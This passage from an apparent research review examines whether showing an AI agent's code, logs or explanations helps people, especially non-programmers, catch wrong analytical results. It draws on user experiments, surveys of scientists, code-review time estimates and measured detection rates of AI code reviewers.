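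Each participant did one financial task with Pista and another with the same agent without these features. They completed 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without it, and detected 2.12 issues per session compared with 1.75. Sabouri and colleagues report no significant improvement in either measure. Participants understood the agent's work better and gave significantly fuller explanations of what it had done. The researchers conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. Several participants said so, but the issue counts provide little support. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

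*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit with agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Fifteen people had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. One group saw the agent's raw logs, including its code. Another saw expandable summaries with warnings about suspicious steps. The MUSE group saw summaries organised by stage of the analysis, with the same kind of warnings and buttons to check or revise a step on the spot.

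| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct tasks, novices | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Correct tasks, experts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

In this study, experts had more than five years of computer science training or had built agents. Novices had done neither, though some may have been able to program. Chen and colleagues report that expertise made no significant difference to time or number of attempts. Their results for each participant suggest that experts succeeded much more often than novices, but only when using raw logs. Each group had just three novices, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is what one would expect if code and logs mainly help people who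 can read them.

The summaries group was the least confident of the three, although it did far better than the raw-logs group and as well as the MUSE group. MUSE's extra controls raised confidence and led people to resolve more warnings (2.8 on average, compared with 0.8), but did not raise the success rate. People tended to act on warnings with an obvious technical fix. They more often left alone warnings about what the data meant, which a domain expert should be best placed to resolve.

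Outside data analysis, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people judged an AI's reasoning more accurately with interactive explanations than with ordinary text, in about the same amount of time.

All of these accuracy gains come from tasks that took between a few minutes and half an hour. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for much longer analyses. The tool displays an agent's plans and findings along a timeline and lets users pause or redirect the analysis. It scored 87 out of 100 for usability in a user study, but that score doesn't measure whether people catch errors.

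The gains may not carry over unchanged to long analyses. ColDeco's users got lost after splitting one formula four times, and a long analysis has far more steps to open. Checking by example would take too long for most people. At five to ten minutes per query, checking an analysis with 50 such steps would take a person four to eight hours, and it would still not show whether those were the right steps to take.

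## Experiments on how visible working changes trust

A display can change how sure people feel without changing how well they judge a result, as with MUSE's extra controls. To test whether seeing code makes trust more accurate, researchers have to measure separately how much people say they trust a result, how often they accept right results, and how often they accept wrong ones.

If an experiment measures only trust or overall accuracy, showing the code can look like a success even when it leads people to accept more wrong results. Suppose that 20 of 100 results are wrong. Without the code, people accept 80% of the right results and 50% of the wrong ones. With the code they feel surer, and accept 90% and 60%. They now make 80 correct decisions instead of 74, because most of the results are right, but they also accept 12 wrong results instead of 10.

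### Explanations in code review

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people who knew Python, about half of whom worked as software developers. Each person accepted or rejected nine proposed changes to Python code, with a recommendation from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They always saw the code, but the amount of explanation from the AI varied. For three changes they got only the recommendation, for three they also got written reasons, and for three they got the reasons plus explanations attached to highlighted lines.

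| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and line explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

The amount of explanation significantly affected trust (F(2,66) = 8.25, p = 0.0006). It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust that remained after allowing for stable differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.2). In pairwise comparisons, trust was significantly higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was significantly higher with reasons alone than with none.

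Every recommendation matched what the software project had actually decided, so the agreement rates show how often people relied on right advice but not how often they would have relied on wrong advice. Participants trusted the full explanations most but followed them less often than the shorter reasons, though that last difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer explanations gave people more to question. Because the advice was always right, questioning it could only lead to worse decisions. One participant thought an explanation contradicted its recommendation and accepted a change that the AI had rightly advised rejecting.

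A programming mistake also paired some sets of code changes with certain levels of explanation more often than with others, so part of the differences may come from the code itself.

Code reviewers may be unusually suspicious of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of reviewers initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, regardless of their experience. A marketing manager who asks ChatGPT for a sales figure may not be as suspicious.

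### A visible formula and a strange apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did test what happens when the machine is wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments with help from a statistical model. Some people saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. The simpler of the two formulas was

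$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Near the end, participants saw an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the formula could see why the prediction was wrong, yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to it than those who did not see the formula (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the difference was not significant in either experiment.

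On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple visible formula no more closely than a hidden one with eight variables. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the visible formula, another case where stated trust did not match reliance.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the visible formula did no measurable harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula did harm again, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing how unusual the apartment was.

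If code has the same effect, a clinician puzzling over a `merge` command might not notice that a study of four patients has six rows. Writing down the expected number of patients before opening the analysis would require almost no effort, and is probably the most useful idea a non-specialist can take from these experiments.

### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. All the versions with AI showed its answer and confidence, and some added an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

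On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without explanations from the AI and 88% with them. When the AI explained its chosen answer, people did better if the answer was right and worse if it was wrong. Both effects were larger than the change in the average, where they mostly cancelled out. The same happened on the logic questions, where the researchers had written the arguments for right and wrong answers in the same style.

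The book reviews were an exception, because explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and they were told after every review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the AI. People who ask an assistant for a number seldom get feedback like that.

Experiments with language models have found much the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites another in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak, so sources presumably help only the people who open them.

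Confidence scores can make people's trust better calibrated on average without helping them find errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people shown these scores trusted high-confidence answers more but could not tell which of those answers were wrong.

### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested an equation that, unlike the formula for apartment prices, nobody could make sense of. In the study, 200 American adults with a master's degree or doctorate read two published abstracts and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

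| Field of degree | People | Average gain in rating from the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains were significant for humanities and social science and for other fields. The result for medicine is too uncertain to interpret, because with 16 people the true gain could be anywhere from about −5 to 11. More experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

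Python code might impress a non-programmer in the same way, but this is an inference. Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics caused the difference, and participants rated quality without having to act on a finding. A real script, unlike the equation, is also related to the result beside it.

None of these three experiments used analysis code. The experiment by Law and colleagues did, and its results suggest the opposite, though many of its participants could program and half of the errors were visible in the output. It is still better evidence about code than experiments on apartments or beer reviews, but its accuracy ratings measure belief rather than reliance. The worry about persuasion therefore applies mostly to code that a person cannot read, especially code shown without output.

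### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice, because checking takes effort. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will skip the check. Explanations should therefore help when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

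Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test the effect of showing an AI's working. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its choice, and others saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Seeing the drawn path made no measurable difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size is slow, while checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is fairly quick. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

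Another version gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"). It contained all the information in the drawing, but people had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the drawing, and did no better than people with no explanation.

At the other extreme, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but the computer had already found the mistake for them. Software can flag a repeated patient in the same way, but it can't flag a misread eligibility rule unless someone has written the rule down.

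*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. It examines 29 comparisons from earlier research to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in the five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 others. The remaining three were ambiguous because people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

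The pattern may look so neat partly because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already published and could have influenced their sorting. Still, their theory explains why highlighting words in a review persuades people without helping them, while showing a path through a maze helps.

### Code that the reader cannot follow

Fok and Weld point out that a faithful explanation can still be useless for checking. Their example is the full list of weights in a large linear model, which describes exactly how the model reached its answer but is far too long for anyone to work through. Verbatim code is about as faithful as an explanation can be, since it is the procedure itself, but even a ten-line Python script puts a non-specialist in a similar position.

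They also borrow conditions from research on how groups solve problems. For one member to convince the others of a correct answer, the group must share a language or notation, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A programmer reading Python meets both conditions. A clinician who knows no Python doesn't meet the first, though she may well recognise a correct table of patients.

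An AI tool does not seem to supply the missing knowledge. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers wrote part of a web application with or without Google's Gemini. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, while access to Gemini made no significant difference. The study is only loosely comparable to auditing, because the developers were writing code.

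The argument about effort can be put as a rough inequality. Let $p$ be the probability of error and $d$ the detection rate, as before, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong result and $c$ the cost of checking. Leaving false alarms aside, checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that 3% of results are wrong and that acting on a wrong one costs $2,000. For a programmer who finds half of the errors, a check is worth $30, or 45 minutes of work at $40 an hour. For a non-specialist who would find 2% of them by reading the code, it is worth $1.20, or less than two minutes. Higher stakes justify more time only if the reader has some chance of finding the error. This may be one reason Virk and Liu's bonus did so little, while a 50-cent bonus worked in the mazes.

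So both theories predict that unreadable code will not help a non-specialist reject wrong results, but they are less clear on whether it does harm. In the maze tasks, people did not accept more wrong answers with written directions than with no explanation. That may not mean hard-to-read working is harmless, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features known to affect trust, and directions like "left, up, right" are unlikely to impress anyone. Eriksson's equation might be a better model for a screen full of Python. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with non-programmers that could settle this.

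Even readable code allows only a partial check. Fok and Weld note that if a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. In another of their examples, the question is which of three exits is closest, and a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one. A single script is similarly limited when a question has several defensible answers, as when trading volume can be measured in dollars or in shares.

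Showing what code does should make it easier to check. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that live programming, which lets programmers validate code in real time, may reduce both the acceptance of wrong code and the rejection of right code. Intermediate tables and small examples help non-specialists in a similar way. But an easy check can also give false reassurance. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that earlier studies describe inspecting data by eye both as a successful check and as a route to overconfidence.

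A person who can't check a result at all may still be right to accept it. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand, not by how each case turned out. By that standard, someone who would do the analysis badly should rely on an agent that is right 97% of the time, and is not at fault when it is wrong. This is a sensible defence of the user, but the code plays no part in the decision. It also compares the agent only with the user, even though the user could often ask someone else.

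### Trusting code because others can check it

Most people who trust open-source software have never read its code. They assume that others have, or that its developers would be embarrassed to publish something bad. *Defining the role of open source software in research reproducibility* (2022) applies this idea to science, where trust in a finding depends on a network of shared information and past actions. It quotes the anthropologist Richard McElreath, who suggests that researchers eventually have reservations about papers whose code shows no sign of open development.

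This second-hand trust can be reasonable, but its value depends on how often someone competent actually looks. If a share $q$ of analyses gets such a check, the checker finds an error with probability $d$ and always reports it, and there are no false alarms, then the probability that an analysis is wrong when nobody has reported a fault is

$$\frac{p(1-qd)}{1-pqd}$$

Suppose that 20% of analyses are wrong and that a checker finds 60% of the errors, as in the spreadsheet experiments. If someone checks every analysis, 9% of those with no reported fault are wrong. If someone checks only one in ten, the figure is 19%, barely below the 20% with no checking. In the audit that Singh and colleagues reported, open code alone did not keep errors out of the articles.

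Publishing code can also be a sign of care, because authors who expect others to read their code have a reason to tidy and test it. That sign is weaker when an AI assistant shows code with every answer, because the presence of a script doesn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Also, only the user sees a script in a private chat. A scientist's published code may attract a rival who wants to find mistakes, but the code behind a manager's sales figure will be lost when the conversation ends unless the manager saves it and sends it to someone who can read it.

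## Observation and surveys of analysts and scientists

In the experiments, researchers mostly decided what people would see and what they had to do with it. Other researchers have studied how people check visible code when they choose their own method, by watching analysts at work, reading scientists' chat logs, and asking programmers how they judged a recent result.

### From the procedure to the data

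Gu and colleagues, who made up the example of Alex and the returned items, also watched 22 real analysts check AI-generated analyses. They all worked at a large software company, in jobs ranging from data scientist to finance manager. Nine were very comfortable with programming. The other 13 could write simple programs at best, and one of them had never written code.

The analysts had to imagine that an intern had given an AI assistant a dataset and a question and wasn't sure of the answer. The answers came from Code Interpreter, a 2023 version of ChatGPT's data analysis tool. The screen showed the tool's explanation next to the original data, intermediate tables and summary charts, and the code was one click away. Analysts could sort and filter the tables but couldn't ask the assistant anything. Each analyst checked one to four analyses in about 40 minutes. Together they made 52 checks,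 39 of wrong analyses and 13 of correct ones.

In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts started with the procedure, reading the explanation or the code to find out what the assistant had done. They usually looked at a table only to confirm a step. When something seemed wrong, they often turned to the data and asked whether it made sense. On 31 occasions, an analyst had noticed a possible problem but not yet settled it. On 17 of these, the analyst went on to examine the data, switching from the procedure in 13 cases.

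One task was to find the five top-rated Nivea products. While following the procedure, one analyst noticed that the assistant had ignored "Nivea Men", which the data listed as a separate brand. The analyst then filtered the original table to look at particular products. Another analyst found the same omission by looking at the tables.

Analysts noticed other problems just by knowing something about the subject. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights sounded like a lot for one day.

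Analysts often noticed errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions. In one task, the question was which hotels ranked lower than in 2021. The assistant wrote that it assumed a column headed "2021" held that year's ranks, but the column was only a flag. The analyst who had never written code was given this task and noticed a problem while working mainly from the data tables.

### How much programming experience mattered

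Some of the programmers started with the code, and one compared checking the analysis to a code review. Analysts who didn't know Python often translated the analysis into terms they knew. One worked out how to do it in SQL, then compared those steps with the assistant's explanation and the code comments. Two others preferred the explanation because they couldn't follow the code.

Some analysts also doubted the intermediate tables because they didn't understand the code. One relied on the original data instead because it wasn't clear how the assistant had produced the tables. Non-specialists can use intermediate tables in place of code only if they believe the tables show what the code did.

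Gu and colleagues list the steps of every check, including whether the analyst noticed a possible problem, but do not report a detection rate. The counts below are grouped by programming experience.

| Checks in which the analyst noticed a possible problem | Wrong analyses | Correct analyses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very comfortable with programming (9 people) | 14 of 18 | 3 of 6 |
| Less comfortable (13 people) | 14 of 21 | 3 of 7 |
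| All | 28 of 39 | 6 of 13 |

An analyst who noticed a possible problem could have suspected something other than the actual error, or dismissed the suspicion, so the detection rate was probably no higher than 72% and the false alarm rate no higher than 46%. The programmers' higher rate on wrong analyses (78% compared with 67%) could easily be due to chance, and the two groups did different mixes of tasks.

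There is little sign here that programming skill determined who noticed problems. But even the group less comfortable with programming regularly analysed data at work, and they had tables to look at. A clinician who rarely handles raw data might do much worse.

Alex's question about returned items was one of the real tasks. Four analysts checked it, and two never noticed a problem. One of those two went through the original data, used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the result when it matched. This check could not catch the error, because the analyst's expectation was based on the same misreading of "items" as the assistant's answer. An analyst who had counted the returned products before reading the explanation would have got 2.

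### A step that did nothing

For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists at an American university and read chat logs from ten of them. Most were confident they could catch the AI's mistakes. Eleven said they ran the code and looked at the output. Four relied partly on the AI's explanations, including one who accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it".

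The logs include cases of misplaced confidence. A psychology PhD student asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a scientific paper into a signal-processing program. The program had to smooth the signal over a window of a certain length and merge events that came close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of code that ran, but the smoothing window was twice as long as it should have been, and the merging step didn't merge any events. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

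The faulty block carried a comment about merging close bursts. An invented block with the same fault might look like this:

```python
# merge close bursts
merged = []
for burst in bursts:
    merged.append(burst)
```

The loop copies every burst into a new list without merging any. Someone who skims the code and reads the comments would conclude that it does the required merging. A reader who can't follow the loop could still test it by entering two bursts that are close enough to merge. The code should return one burst, but it returns two.

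In another case, a biologist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of camera-control code. ChatGPT added it but also removed the lines that turned the cameras on. The biologist found out the next day, because there was no data from the night before. A smoothing window of the wrong length is harder to notice, because the program still produces a plausible set of events.

A third scientist asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling, although the two checks gave participants different instructions. All three scientists had given ChatGPT long blocks of code or received them from it. O'Brien could not estimate how common such misses are, because the scientists chose which logs to share.

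### What 506 accounts mention

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* contains the largest collection of evidence about everyday checking. In July and August 2025, 527 researchers who program each described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Nearly all were in the United States, and most used ChatGPT. Half had at least six years of programming experience. The study team could classify 506 of the accounts.

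| Check mentioned | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart | 82 | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or other references | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Using a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
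| Asking a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Calculating by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking another AI | 2 | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mentioned only one check, though an account could mention several. If a researcher wrote only "I tested it", the team counted that as running the code. A test suite is a set of inputs with known correct outputs that a programmer can rerun after every change.

Coding agents already run their own code, so running it again, the most common check in these accounts, adds very little unless the user also examines the output.

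The usefulness of a quick check also depends on the task. In 56 of the 100 accounts about charts, people mentioned looking at the chart, which may be enough if the request was to change the colours. For data preparation, such as merging two tables, 26 of 121 people mentioned only running the code, a check that the clinician's faulty join would have passed. For debugging, 31 of 88 mentioned only running the code, and their accounts don't show whether the fix removed the cause of the error or just the error message.

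Some people did much better. One made two small data files with answers that were easy to work out, and ran the code on them. Another ran the code on a small dataset with a known regression result. The team suggests that AI tools should offer to create small test datasets, so that users don't have to think of doing so themselves.

The team also distinguishes between checks that stay within the conversation with the AI and checks that bring in independent evidence. The first kind includes running the code and asking the same AI to explain it. The second kind includes consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, asking a colleague and calculating by hand. At most 99 of the 506 accounts, or about 20%, mentioned any of these last four checks, and the number is lower if some accounts mentioned more than one.

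In one account, a researcher reviewing a paper knew the subject well enough to notice that something was wrong, but the code ran to about 2,000 lines. The researcher described the problem to ChatGPT, which located the error immediately. This approach might suit domain experts, but this is only one success story, and people who tried it and got a wrong answer may not have realized it.

### Confidence that does not follow the checks

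The same researchers rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output. Less experienced programmers tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while more experienced programmers tended to trust themselves more. Trust in the AI and in themselves was equal at about four years of experience.

Experience made no measurable difference to which checks people mentioned or how many. More experienced people tended to be slightly more confident in evaluating the output (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

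People who mentioned more checks were not reliably more confident in their evaluation of the output (r = 0.05, p = 0.29), nor were people who mentioned any one of the five most common checks. Confidence in evaluating the output was more closely related to confidence in the AI (r = 0.33) and in doing the task alone (r = 0.30), though the larger of these correlations accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

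Trust in the tool may partly replace checking, or the written accounts may be too rough a measure. If someone who wrote "I ran it" also compared the totals with last year's, the data would omit that check, and such omissions could hide a real link between checking and confidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* does not rule out either explanation.

The accounts come from a larger survey of 868 scientists, reported in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025). The best predictor of how productive respondents felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Inexperienced programmers and those who made little use of testing, code review and version control also felt more productive. They may really have saved more time, since they had more to gain, but accepting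 a long script feels productive at the time even if the script is wrong.

The percentages for each check are probably rough minimums, because people leave out what seems obvious, although some may have exaggerated how careful they were. Everyone in the sample already programmed, so the 19.4% who mentioned reading the code does not show how many non-specialists would read it or what they would understand. But if programmers seldom mention reading the code, probably few non-specialists read it closely.

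### People without programming experience

*From Prompting to Verification* is a survey of people, including non-specialists, who build software by prompting an AI. Its participants in early 2026 were 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. About a third of the non-developers (17 people) had used AI this way for data analysis or charts.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their responses to any of six statements about the quality of AI-generated code, including one that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. However, the statements were general, and a person can agree that AI code hides problems without knowing where to look for them.

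The groups differed more in what they did when something went wrong. Participants rated how much they agreed that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt the AI again instead of debugging the code themselves. Prompting again may be the sensible choice with a good agent, but the user first has to notice the error.

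About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only ones who said they never did were non-developers. But non-developers were not significantly more likely than developers to say that they ran code without checking it or trusted code they didn't fully understand.

The differences seemed to come from practice. When the researchers controlled for how long people had used AI to code, how many hours a week they did so, and how much they coded without it, the group a person belonged to no longer predicted any of the differences. People who coded more without AI said they checked AI-written code more often. The estimates are imprecise, and professionals' odds of checking more often could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 times those of non-developers. The survey also relied on self-reports, so it didn't measure whether professionals found more errors.

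### How many social scientists use agents

Most of the scientists in the 2025 survey did not yet use coding agents, but that is changing. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

Thirty-nine percent of economists and 25% of political scientists regularly used agents, compared with only 6% of researchers in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors.

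The respondents had volunteered for a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. But Anthropic did not count people who used agents only through general desktop apps, and more people have probably started using agents since March.

### Missed errors leave no trace

These findings are consistent with the experiments in several ways. The student who accepted the merging step seems to have assumed that the code did what was asked, as beginners did in the experiment by Zi and colleagues. The scientists' confidence was as weak a guide as that of the students who inspected spreadsheets. Some of the 22 analysts caught errors by comparing a result with something they already knew, which requires no Python.

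But observation mostly can't show how well people's checks work, because that requires knowing which results were wrong. Gu and colleagues knew which of their analyses were wrong, and O'Brien found a few errors by reading logs. In the surveys, neither the researchers nor the respondents know which of the accepted results were wrong.

Experience does not correct this, because people remember the errors they caught and never learn about most of the ones they missed. Suppose two scientists each check 100 AI-generated results. The first gets 5 wrong results and catches them all. The second gets 20 and also catches 5. Both remember catching 5 errors and missing none, so they could answer every question in these surveys identically. But the first caught 100% of the errors and the second caught 25%, so 15 of the 95 results the second scientist accepted are wrong.

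Nobody has redone a sample of the results that the interviewed scientists accepted, so it is unclear whether their confidence was justified. O'Brien instead cites another experiment, in which programmers overlooked errors in 39% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. If scientists miss errors at anything like that rate, most of those interviewed were too confident.

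## Reports of review procedures and the time they take

People rarely learn which errors they missed, so some research teams have replaced each user's own judgement with a set procedure. Most reports of these procedures come from the people who designed them, and almost none include a control group.

The designers agree that checking code now takes much longer than writing it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, estimates that agents can write thousands of working lines in minutes, while validating them can take days or weeks. The estimate is based on one astronomer's experience rather than measurement, but older studies of code inspection make it plausible.

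### A working day for 1,500 lines

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own code. Developers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. An article on CM Crossroads about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 recommends reading at most 300 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis and counted only the defects that reviewers found. Formal inspections by a team are much slower. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Inspection rate*, gives a figure of up to 40 person-hours to inspect 500 statements.

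| Pace | Time for a 1,500-line analysis |
| --- | --- |
| 500 lines an hour, the upper limit from Cisco | 3 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 7.5 hours |
| Formal team inspection, counting a statement as a line | Up to 120 person-hours |

A reader who reviews 200 lines an hour and stops every 90 minutes needs five sittings to read 1,500 lines, and may still miss nearly half of the defects. At $40 an hour, the review costs $300. If 3% of analyses are wrong and the reader finds half of the errors, the review is worth paying for only when acting on a wrong result would cost more than $20,000.

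These rates are for people who know the programming language. A non-specialist could spend the same 7.5 hours on the script and find hardly any implementation errors. Redoing the analysis by hand takes longer. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours replicating one published study, and an AI system did about as well. The team found the study's description ambiguous about how to construct a scale measuring racism, which left room to adjust the scale until the numbers matched the published results.

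A non-specialist could use the day better by checking database queries. At the pace of the students in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, they could check 45 to 90 by choosing the right output for small examples. Alternatively, they could pay a programmer the $300.

### The World Bank team's procedure

Singh and colleagues' team at the World Bank used to hold rounds of peer review, in which about 15 people each quarter checked each other's code against standard checklists. Participants said they learned something new even in repeat rounds, but it was hard to find the time.

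In November 2026 the team described an AI version. It is a "skill", a set of written instructions and reference material that makes an agent follow the same steps every time. An agent that is simply asked to review some code may look for different errors on different days. The skill has more than 60 checks, drawn from the old lists, and works as follows:

1. The researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data.
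2. The agent reads the code and documentation. It does not run scripts, open data or change files.
3. The agent reports where each problem is, rates it from low to critical, and recommends a next step. The rating reflects how much the problem could affect the research, not how hard it is to fix.
4. The agent marks each problem "Yes" if it can make the fix itself, "Conditional" if it first needs a fact or decision from the researcher, or "No" if the fix requires an analytical judgement, such as how to define the sample.
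5. The researcher chooses which problems to fix. Only then does the agent edit the files, using Git, a system that records every change so that people can inspect and reverse it.

The marks in step 4 could suit a domain expert. A clinician may not be able to judge a `merge` command but can say which patients belong in the study. The "Yes" fixes are riskier because the clinician has to approve a code change without being able to judge it.

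Singh and colleagues tested the skill on a small made-up package with three planted errors. Two were the Stata commands `merge m:m` and `duplicates drop, force`. In the third, a comment described the standard errors as allowing for similarities between people in the same village, but the code calculated a different kind. The skill rated all three as high severity and also caught a hard-coded file path.

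This is a demonstration more than a test. The three planted errors are the ones Singh and colleagues use to explain what the skill looks for. Even if they had been a random sample, a reviewer that finds only 37% of errors would find all three about 5% of the time. Singh and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate or how the skill performs on long scripts or unlisted errors. They hope it will help researchers who lack expert coding skills, but report no trial with them.

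### What a review without data must miss

The skill can catch `merge m:m` because that command is suspicious regardless of the data. The clinician's faulty join, however, used a line that would be harmless if every patient had come only once. An agent that reads only the script could warn that nobody had checked for repeated patients, but it would have to give the same warning about every safe join written that way.

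The agent also can't see that one clinic recorded blood pressure in the wrong units, or that a column contains 999,996 where people declined to answer, unless the documentation includes this. If someone edited the code without rerunning it, the agent may be reviewing a script that did not produce the results.

Running the code fills some of these gaps. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had an AI rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and compare the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. Someone still has to work out which discrepancies matter, and the clinician's join would pass this kind of check.

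### How often AI reviewers are right

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured an AI reviewer's detection rate and false alarm rate on scientific code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to steps of research problems, and tests written by scientists determined which solutions were wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then read 81 wrong and 150 correct solutions eight times each, without seeing the tests. The bottom two rows of the table apply the reviewer's rates to the earlier hypothetical set of 100 analyses, of which 20 are wrong.

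| | One reading | Any of eight readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 62% | 73% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 36% |
| Correct analyses flagged, out of 80 | 16 | 29 |
| Chance that an unflagged analysis is wrong | 11% | 10% |

One reading reduces the chance of error from 20% to 11%. Seven more readings barely reduce it further and nearly double the number of false alarms.

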